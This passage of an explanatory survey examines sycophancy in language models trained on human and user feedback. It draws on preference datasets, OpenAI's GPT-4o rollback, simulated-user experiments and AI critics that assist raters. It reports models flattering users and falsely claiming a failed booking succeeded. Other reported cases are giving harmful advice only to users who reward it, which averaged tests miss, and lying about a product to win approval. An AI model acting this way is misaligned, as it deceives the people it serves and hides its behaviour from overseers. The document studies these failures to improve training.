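| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fit the researchers' conclusion fairly well, but Chatbot Arena doesn't. Chatbot Arena's largest net preference in the table, +23.4 points, is for answers that endorse invalid moral claims, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel. Its preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points for claims where a mistake would do little harm to 16.3 for claims where it could do serious harm, while the preference in HH-RLHF fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

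The figure for invalid moral claims needs some caution. The researchers report every group with more than 100 comparisons, and in a group barely above that size, chance could move the result by about 13 points either way. The grader also decided which moral claims were invalid, and people might reasonably dispute those decisions.

### How strongly raters favour unwarranted agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted how often only the chosen answer agreed inappropriately with the user. In HH-RLHF this happened in 8.8% of pairs, while only the rejected answer did so in 6.4%, a net difference of 2.3 points. In the Arena the figures were 10.9% and 8.8%, and in Community Alignment they were almost equal. The researchers describe these differences as slight.

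The differences are small mainly because, in most pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately with the user or neither did. When exactly one did, HH-RLHF's raters chose it 58% of the time and the Arena's voters 55%. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the 59% for agreement of all kinds, which suggests that its raters made little distinction between deserved and undeserved agreement.

Arena voters did better with the opposite mistake. When exactly one answer wrongly challenged a valid claim, they rejected that answer 74% of the time. If they had simply liked agreement, they would have favoured undeserved agreement about as strongly as they opposed undeserved criticism. They opposed the criticism much more strongly, so they seem to have had some sense of who was right. In HH-RLHF, raters rejected the wrongly critical answer 59% of the time.

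These are all raw comparisons, so an answer that agreed with the user may have won because it was also longer or clearer. Sharma and colleagues controlled for such qualities but did not separate valid claims from invalid ones. An analysis that did both would be more conclusive than either study alone.

### How a small or deserved preference can grow

Even the slight preference in HH-RLHF could have a large effect on a policy. A 58% chance of choosing the answer that inappropriately agrees with the user corresponds to a reward gap of 0.32. If the answers did not differ in any other way that affected reward, a policy that initially agreed with a false claim 30% of the time would agree 45% of the time at β = 2. Stronger optimisation would raise this rate further, as in the calculation for answer length.

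A preference for deserved agreement could also do harm if the reward model learns it too broadly. Suppose the user is right in 90% of the labelled pairs, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 70% of those. In the other 10% the user is wrong, and raters choose the agreeing answer only 40% of the time. The raters usually choose correctly in both cases. But a reward model that can't distinguish the two cases would fit the overall agreement rate of 67% and give agreement an advantage of 0.71 everywhere. At β = 2, agreement with false claims would rise from 30% to 64%. With a reward model that could distinguish them, it would fall to 16%.

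Real reward models are somewhere in between, and they probably do worst on claims that are hard for the models themselves to check, such as Sharma and colleagues' hardest misconceptions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't train a model on the labels, so they can't say how much it happens. They suggest checking the mix of valid and invalid claims before training and giving more weight to cases where raters rewarded a correction.

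### AI judges with a rubric about values

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the preference for agreement. Developers may want a judge's rubric to reward qualities such as empathy, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of such a rubric.

They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, out of 3,602 derived from a catalogue of values seen in real conversations with AI models. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite rubric that played it down.

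The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately with each of the 40 rubrics. They used GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to a request and learns to produce more of those that score above the group's average. It computes an advantage for answer $i$ by dividing the difference by the spread of scores in the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

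This division means that a small preference can have as much influence as a large one. If four answers score 5, 5, 5 and 6, the best one gets the same advantage as if the scores had been 1, 1, 1 and 10. A judge who always scores the agreeable answer slightly higher can therefore change the policy a lot when little else separates the answers.

After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests, while models trained with the opposite rubrics did so in 36.93%. The 2.95-point gap was modest, but it had the same direction for all 20 values. It was 0.34 points after ten steps and 1.66 after 500, and was still growing when training ended. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

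A developer would care more about the comparison with a judge given a neutral rubric. Models trained that way agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time. Emphasising a value raised that rate by about two percentage points, and playing it down lowered it by about one. The researchers had picked these values because they expected trouble. For 20 values picked at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a small model to agree too much, but not how often developers write such rubrics or how a larger model would respond.

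### Whether preference training is the main cause

If preference labels were the main source of sycophancy, it should appear or rise sharply when developers train models on them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They checked whether each copy abandoned correct answers under pressure, shared the opinions of users who described themselves, and flattered people who asked for advice.

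Most of the sycophancy appeared before any preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after the preference stage. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase came from a final stage of OLMo 3's training that used checkable rewards and no preference labels, which raised the rate at which the model sided with the user's opinion from 82% to 94%.

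These results count against the idea that preference labels alone make models sycophantic, but they don't rule out that the labels contribute. Yang and colleagues found an internal direction in each model that tracked sycophancy, and in all three preference datasets the chosen answers lay further along it than the rejected ones. Also, many of the example answers used for fine-tuning were written by other models that had been through preference training, so some of the agreement in those examples may have come indirectly from human raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies that made those models can check this.

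In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models from five families. They reported that raw language models largely don't give up an answer when the user objects, while every model with later training does. Yang and colleagues found that raw models gave up correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. The tests differed, and raw models are hard to test because they often invent the user's next message instead of answering. The studies differ on where the behaviour begins, but neither found that it begins only with preference labels.

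How often a model agrees with a user also depends on what it has been told about them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user just before a message that invited inappropriate agreement. The description raised the rate of such agreement by 7.0 points on average. Every model's rate rose, by as little as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference. Raters who never see the user's description could not tell that an answer had changed to suit it. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the users were invented and the messages were written to elicit agreement.

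### When the rater wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when people rate answers to their own prompts. A person who asks "Why do vaccines cause autism?" probably believes that they do, and may choose an answer because it matches that belief. A stranger has no such reason unless they share the misconception.

Suppose, for illustration, that people choose the answer that matches their own belief 80% of the time, and that 30% of strangers share the author's mistake. Authors then choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and strangers choose it 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% of the time. With the same answers to compare, a reward model trained on authors' choices would learn to favour agreement, while one trained on strangers' choices would learn to favour correction.

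Strangers might still reward agreement for other reasons, for example because it seems kind to the user. In Sharma and colleagues' test with misconceptions, raters sometimes chose the agreeing answer even though they were not the users who held the misconceptions. But that test had no comparison group of authors, and some of the strangers may have shared the misconceptions.

The conjecture is hard to test on Bhattacharjee and colleagues' three datasets, even though they differ greatly in how strongly raters favoured agreement, because it is unclear whether the raters in two of them wrote their own prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters wrote theirs. For HH-RLHF, the paper says that crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer "as if they had written the requests", which leaves open whether they had. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't say who wrote the prompts in Community Alignment.

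If HH-RLHF's raters wrote their own prompts and Community Alignment's didn't, the stronger preference for agreement would appear in the two datasets where the conjecture predicts it. If HH-RLHF's raters didn't write the prompts, that would count against the conjecture, because they favoured agreement as strongly as the Arena's raters, who did. The Arena's large preference for invalid moral claims, compared with only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, might be expected from people judging responses about their own disputes, but the two datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions.

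In a proper test, the author of each prompt and several strangers would compare the same two answers, and the researchers would know the author's mistakes in advance. This would cost less than most of the experiments described here. Companies that train on ratings from their own users have a particular reason to run it, because nearly everyone who rates a deployed chatbot's answers also wrote the prompt.

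## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains on ratings from its own users. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because the new version was too sycophantic. Within days OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the training and testing in much more detail. Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

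### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

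Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had first tested separately, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations, and better use of feedback. To make better use of feedback, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The existing reward combined signals such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it.

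OpenAI's two posts differ slightly on how new the use of thumbs feedback was. In the first, OpenAI writes as if it routinely used this feedback to teach its models, while in the second it describes an "additional" reward signal introduced with the update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in some other way.

### An early assessment of the cause

OpenAI knows what it put into the update and when it released it, but is much less sure why the model became sycophantic. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it sometimes favours more agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

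A made-up example shows how a new signal can overcome an old one. Suppose the main reward scores correcting a user's false claim 0.5 higher than agreeing with it, and the thumbs reward scores agreeing 1 higher. If the thumbs reward gets 40% of the weight, agreement comes out ahead by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. At β = 2, a policy that agreed 30% of the time would then agree 34% of the time, whereas the main reward alone would have reduced this to 14%. For agreement to rise in this example, the thumbs reward has to favour it as well as dilute the main reward. If the thumbs reward scored both responses equally, agreement would still fall, to 19%.

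OpenAI has published no experiment that isolates the cause, such as training the update again without the thumbs reward, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two models. It also hasn't published the weights of the signals, or how often GPT-4o flattered people before and after the update. The rollback to the earlier version, which gave more balanced answers, shows that something in the update was responsible, but it doesn't show which part because it reversed all the changes at once.

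People who cite the episode as proof that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback makes models sycophantic are therefore claiming more than OpenAI did. The explanation is plausible and fits the preference for agreement in the datasets described earlier. But the episode is weaker evidence about the cause than its fame suggests, and it is more informative about testing.

### Why the tests passed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs a new version on fixed sets of test questions, which it calls offline evaluations. The April update generally did well on them, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as people becoming emotionally reliant on a model, but had not made that research part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly measured whether the model would help with malicious requests.

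OpenAI also ran an A/B test that gave a small number of users the new version while the rest kept the old one. The company compared the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and use of ChatGPT. The users with the new version seemed to like it.

The A/B test result was weak evidence that the model had improved, because the test used much the same measure as the training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them in the test, whether or not its answers are better.

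The only warning came from expert testers, employees who chat at length with each new version before release. Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed the vague unease of a few experts against good numbers and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

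The decision to release the update looks worse in hindsight than it must have at the time. Expert testers presumably often feel that a new version is slightly off, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. OpenAI's stronger criticism of itself is that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but still had no test for it.

### How users differ from paid raters

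Rating a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT is a different task from annotation, and most of the differences make users more inclined to reward responses that agree with them.

Users judge conversations about themselves, so they may favour agreement where a stranger would not, as Shapira and colleagues conjectured. They also judge immediately. Someone who asks whether to send an angry message to a colleague can rate the answer before sending the message and seeing how the colleague replies.

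ChatGPT users usually see only one answer, so they may never find out about a problem that it ignores. Annotators and Chatbot Arena voters compare two answers and can notice when one raises a problem that the other ignores.

Rating is optional, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks come from people who felt strongly enough to bother, and these people may not be typical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 people like a flattering answer and 4% of them click thumbs-up, while 1% of the other 400 click thumbs-down. The answer gets 24 thumbs up and 4 down, or 86% positive. A franker answer pleases 700 of 1,000, but less strongly, so only 1% of them click thumbs-up, while 2% of the 300 who dislike it click thumbs-down. That makes 7 up and 6 down, or 54% positive. The frank answer gets a much lower rating even though more people liked it. A developer could detect this by asking a random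 sample of users for their opinion.

The model also tends to know more about users than about annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that a model normally has no information about the particular annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. A user's messages and any stored memories give the model information about the person who will rate its answer. Annotators who write their own prompts and chat with the model are an exception, because their messages provide similar clues.

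### What only the user knows

Developers have good reasons to want this feedback anyway. According to Williams and colleagues, it costs nothing to collect, rewards what makes people use the product, and could let a model adapt to each person. OpenAI's simpler reason is that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Users often know things that no hired rater could find out, even with more training. In the invented import job, the engineer knows roughly how many customers the company has and could see that 212 are missing. An annotator who reads the same conversation a month later doesn't have that number. Users also know whether the code ran on their own machine, whether an explanation was too advanced for them, and whether a draft letter sounds like them.

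Users can also tell when a model treats them unfairly. In the data described earlier, Chatbot Arena's voters rejected undeserved criticism more reliably than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did. The two groups saw different requests and answers, so the difference may have other causes, but the voters probably benefited from knowing their own situation.

Feedback from users also helped to end the episode. OpenAI monitored it along with other signals over the weekend, and in its first post the company thanked everyone who had spoken up. OpenAI doesn't explain why the full release revealed within two days a problem the A/B test had missed. One likely reason is that people complained in words. A complaint that ChatGPT has just praised a terrible plan identifies the fault, while the average thumbs rating can rise even as such complaints arrive. So a developer could use complaints and thumbs-downs to find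 faults for people to investigate, without training the model to get thumbs-ups.

### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues did make thumbs ratings the training target, using simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to avoid harmful answers. Another language model played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. After each round, the updated model held new conversations and received new ratings, until its rating stopped rising.

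The conversations were about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward some bad answers, such as those that supported a harmful plan. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to give those answers in all four settings, though in most of them it had rarely done so at the start. In the travel conversations, the booking tool failed but the users couldn't see this, so the model learned to tell them that their booking had succeeded. This is the same problem as the hidden installation failure, except that here the agent writes the report itself.

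We would expect a model to learn what every user rewards, so the more important experiment made only some users susceptible. Each conversation about personal problems began with a short description suggesting that the user either relied heavily on the chatbot or made their own decisions. Only the reliant users rewarded harmful support. Even when they were just 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful answers while treating everyone else properly.

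Two per cent is enough because a policy can respond to each kind of user separately. Suppose harmful support starts at 5% of answers for everyone and, compared with a proper answer, earns a reward of 1 from susceptible users and −1 from the others. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the average reward for harmful support is −0.96, and its share falls to 0.8% at β = 2, by the exact solution given earlier. If the model can tell them apart, the share falls to 0.7% for most users but rises to 28% for the susceptible ones. The overall share still falls from 5% to 1.3%, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that training had made the model safer.

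This is roughly what happened when Williams and colleagues gave their models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The trained models often did no worse than the original, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. OpenAI's A/B test also relied on totals over all users, so it could have missed a similar pattern. Nobody has published evidence that GPT-4o's behaviour differed between users in this way.

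Williams and colleagues tried remedies that only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to stop the harmful answers but improved the models' scores on the standard tests. They also had a second model remove conversations that looked harmful before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

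How far these results apply to real chatbots depends on how realistic the simulation is. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm, so the results can't show how many real people would. They acknowledge that they didn't test real users, partly because such an experiment could hurt people, and argue that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority would reward harm. The user descriptions also gave the model an easy clue to who would do so. A separate check found that the exact clue didn't matter, but there was always one, and real users don't identify themselves so clearly.

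Another difference is that these models learned mainly from thumbs feedback. OpenAI's thumbs reward was one signal among several, and the others were supposed to limit its effect. The experiment is best read as showing what thumbs feedback can do when some users reward harmful responses and nothing else in training is strong enough to counteract that feedback.

### How affirming models are

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. They then tested with real people whether users prefer a model that takes their side, which simulated users can't show. *Science* published the study in March 2026.

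They meant sycophancy to cover more than agreement with a claim. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that the user did what was right for them, it has both contradicted and flattered the user. A test that checks only for agreement with the user's stated belief would count this reply as frank.

According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the models endorsed users 49% more often than people did. An Associated Press story on ScienceAlert gives the same figure in nearly the same words. The figure is very probably a difference in percentage points, which is a much larger gap than the rise from, say, 40% to 60% that most readers would assume. In the study's preprint, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of general requests for advice and the models in about 86%, a difference of 47 points. On 2,000 posts from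 a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases and people in none. The average of these two differences is 49 points.

The human endorsement rate on the Reddit posts is zero by construction, because Cheng and colleagues picked only posts where the forum had judged against the poster. In one, someone had left their rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The forum blamed the poster, while GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. A third collection described harmful, deceitful or irresponsible actions, and the models endorsed the user 47% of the time.

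The percentages for general advice and harmful actions leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user did. With general advice, the typical model gave only 885 clear answers to 3,027 requests, so the 86% is based on fewer than a third of the answers. When the researchers counted all answers, nearly every model still endorsed users more often than people did. They also note that their human advice came from Reddit and professional columnists and probably reflects American norms.

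One of the 11 models was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the April update can't have created this behavior, though it may have made it much stronger.

### What people made of the affirming model

The published study has over 2,400 participants, 1,604 of them in the two experiments that the preprint describes. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the author of a Reddit post and read an answer saying either that they were in the right or that they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to treat their actions as justified, and for the other half, as unjustified. Everyone then answered the same questions, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

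| Difference in average score, affirming against disapproving model | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morality | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

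The second column is the more realistic test and the source of the 25% and 10% figures in press reports such as KIOS's *AI's a suck up*. These figures are changes in an average score: 25% is about one point on the seven-point scale, and 10% is about half a point.

The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether the affirming version made people more sure of themselves or the disapproving one made them less sure. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had at least blamed the author, but in the real ones nobody knew who had been at fault, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous cases. Some participants who felt more in the right after the conversation may well have been in the right. The result is good evidence that a short conversation can change how people judge their own behaviour, but weaker evidence that it moved them away from the truth. The participants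 also reported what they intended to do, not what they did afterwards.

The lower rows of the table matter most for training. People rated the affirming model's answers higher and trusted it more, so a developer who optimised for their ratings would push the model towards affirmation. The preference was modest, though, as people rated the other chatbot's answers only 9% lower even though it had instructions to treat their conduct as morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues did not collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback or train a model on the ratings, so the size of the effect on a real product is unknown.

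People also didn't seem to notice the flattery. When participants described their chatbot in their own words, 7% of those with the affirming version and 8% of those with the other version called it objective or unbiased. This may be partly because the models seldom tell users outright that they are right. Asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model called this unconventional but said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The affirming chatbot also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so users had fewer reminders that there was another side.

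Lee told reporters that these judgements stayed the same when the researchers made the delivery of the answers more neutral but kept the content. Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed the GPT-4o update's tone. A company that only made its model sound less gushing could remove this most visible symptom without changing the one-sided advice.

### What developers changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including sycophancy, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to its expert testers, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. In its first post, it had already promised to revise how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say in the posts whether it kept the thumbs reward in training.

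Changing a model's instructions is a quicker remedy, and OpenAI did this on the first Sunday night. According to Stanford University, Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. ScienceAlert mentions a working paper by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a chatbot was less sycophantic when it first turned the user's statement into a question. These methods don't change which answers get high ratings, so later training on the same ratings could bring the sycophancy back.

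Developers' own measurements suggest that sycophancy has fallen since. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the GPT-5 version that reasons at length, where lower is better. For GPT-5, Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists a 69% drop in sycophancy in real conversations with free users and a 75% drop with paying users. Anthropic reports in its post on protecting users' well-being that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions.

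The 2026 system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, are harder to compare with these figures. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on an automated audit of many behaviours, but an overall result can improve without any change in sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance in users under 18. Emotional reliance is a related danger, but a model can avoid encouraging it and still be sycophantic towards those users. According to the card, the test also consists of difficult cases and doesn't show how often the problem occurs in normal use.

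Each company wrote its own tests and scored its own models, so scores from different companies can't be compared. An average score could also hide a model that flatters only the few users who reward it, as the experiments with simulated users showed. OpenAI and Anthropic could check for this by reporting sycophancy separately for different kinds of users, such as people who often ask for personal advice.

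## Raters given an AI critic, the later outcome or an eye tracker

Instructions to a chatbot, a penalty on agreement and a model of the rater's beliefs all leave the raters' labels unchanged. Some researchers have instead tried to improve the labels by giving raters an AI critic that points out flaws, or by showing them the outcome before asking for a rating. Researchers have also given the reward model estimates of where readers look.

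### A list of flaws to check

An AI critic reads an output and writes down what is wrong with it. Checking a suspected mistake usually takes less time than finding one. In the import job, a critic would only need to write that attempt A skips every record that fails, and the rater could confirm this in seconds from the changed lines of code.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to write and criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Raters then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some also saw up to eight criticisms from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

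Raters with this help listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The number of minor flaws they found rose the most, but the number of serious flaws also rose.

Some of these extra flaws might not have been real. Raters edited only 15% of the criticisms they adopted, so they could have been accepting whatever the model suggested. To check this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and then judge other raters' criticisms of those summaries. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it.

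The writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid when raters had help and 73% when they didn't. Because raters listed more criticisms with help, both kinds increased. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4.

### Bugs that the critic invents

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied critiques of code rather than summaries. Its critic, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF. Raters inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they could easily tell which critiques missed it. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained CriticGPT against it.

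"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" compared CriticGPT with human reviewers of the kind who rate ChatGPT's code. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, other raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. They preferred reviews by people with CriticGPT's help to reviews by people alone 60% of the time.

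People using CriticGPT overlooked fewer serious problems than people working alone, but they also reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints. CriticGPT on its own reported more of both than people using it did, and ordinary ChatGPT reported more still. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's rate of such complaints as still quite high.

In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open only files inside a directory called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also open files in a directory called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out this security hole, but it also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the request hadn't mentioned writing. A rater who took both comments equally seriously would mark the code down for a harmless choice.

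The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. CriticGPT produced 28 candidate critiques, and a search picked the one with the highest

$$\text{reward-model score} + m \times \text{number of criticised passages}$$

A larger $m$ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. Nobody knows which $m$ would give the best training labels. Finding out would take a separate round of RLHF for each value of $m$, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

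CriticGPT also critiqued ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked as flawless. When it reported a problem and a person reviewed the answer with the critique, the rating fell substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, while the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general. People may also agree too readily with a criticism they have just read.

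RLHF mostly uses comparisons, where the evidence that AI critics help is weaker. Saunders and colleagues had single raters compare two summaries and checked their choices against the combined judgement of five unassisted raters. Critiques written by people made the choices more accurate, but the gain from the model's critiques was small enough to be due to chance. McAleese and colleagues gave raters 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair without running either, and critiques didn't help significantly. They suspect the task was unfair to the critic, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to write a correct program while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug. Another possible reason is that when a critic finds fault with both outputs, the rater still has to decide which is worse.

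Neither group compared a model trained on labels from assisted raters with one trained on ordinary labels. There is good evidence that critics help people find flaws, but it is an assumption that this help leads to a better-behaved model.

### When raters copy the assistant

If an assistant gives a verdict as well as listing flaws, raters may copy the verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and careful human raters had supplied the reference labels.

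An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of its verdicts agreed, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

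These figures show how the same help can raise raters' accuracy overall but lower it on difficult sentences, where a developer most needs a person's judgement. If raters copied the AI's verdict on a random half of the sentences and judged the rest as before, their accuracy would rise from 80.6% to about 84% over the whole set, but fall from 71.3% to about 66% on the 280 difficult sentences.

Jain and colleagues tried ten versions of the assistant. Raters relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence. When it showed only search results and quoted evidence, it helped raters where the AI was right and did no harm where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when raters had this help with the difficult sentences.

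As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict made them worse. A single-session trial would have missed this, so a company that gives its raters an assistant would need to keep testing whether it helps.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem when people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was correct. When it was wrong, their accuracy changed by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance, and they adopted the wrong suggestion 61% of the time. This imbalance did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

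In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had filled in on tables of emissions data. Those with more negative views of AI missed fewer of its mistakes and were more accurate overall, though they also changed more labels that had been right. The quality of the AI's labels on the first three tables didn't affect how people treated the next seven, so they don't seem to have adjusted their trust to its performance.

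Raters who copy a critic also make similar mistakes, which more labels won't correct. For example, raters using the same critic may all mark down the same harmless choice. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could add consistent biases of this kind.

An AI critic can also mislead raters by missing problems. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) points out that when an AI misses something in a medical image, nothing prompts the person to look again. A rater could likewise take a short list of trivial complaints as a sign that the code is otherwise fine. The same paper warns that trials can hide over-reliance if the answer key contains the AI's mistakes, because people who copy those mistakes are marked correct. This is most likely when the AI was trained on the same public dataset that supplies the key.

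### Rating after the purchase

A critic can point out flaws in advice, but the rater still has to guess what will happen to someone who follows it. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) shows the rater a simulated outcome before they give feedback.

In its main example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. Only the chatbot can read the specifications, which show that none of the three has 8K. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer leaves without buying a television. A dishonest one claims that television A has 8K, and the customer happily buys it.

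The researchers score the result by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something unsuitable scores −1. Buying something suitable scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

A customer who rates the chat straight away has to go by the expected utility,

$$V_{\text{now}} = \sum_s b(s \mid \text{conversation})\; U(s)$$

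where $b$ is how likely the customer thinks each possible state of affairs $s$ is, and $U(s)$ is what the decision would be worth in it. The chatbot's words change $b$ but not the television. Suppose the customer is 90% sure that the false claim is true and that no suitable set is cheaper. The false answer then looks worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and the honest answer looks worth 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would prefer the false answer 69% of the time. Once they know that the television isn't 8K, its value is −1, and they would prefer the false answer only 27% of the time.

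Immediate feedback therefore rewards whatever raises the customer's hopes. This mistake is like the one about the hidden failed installation, but here the missing fact is about the future, so a more complete log wouldn't help.

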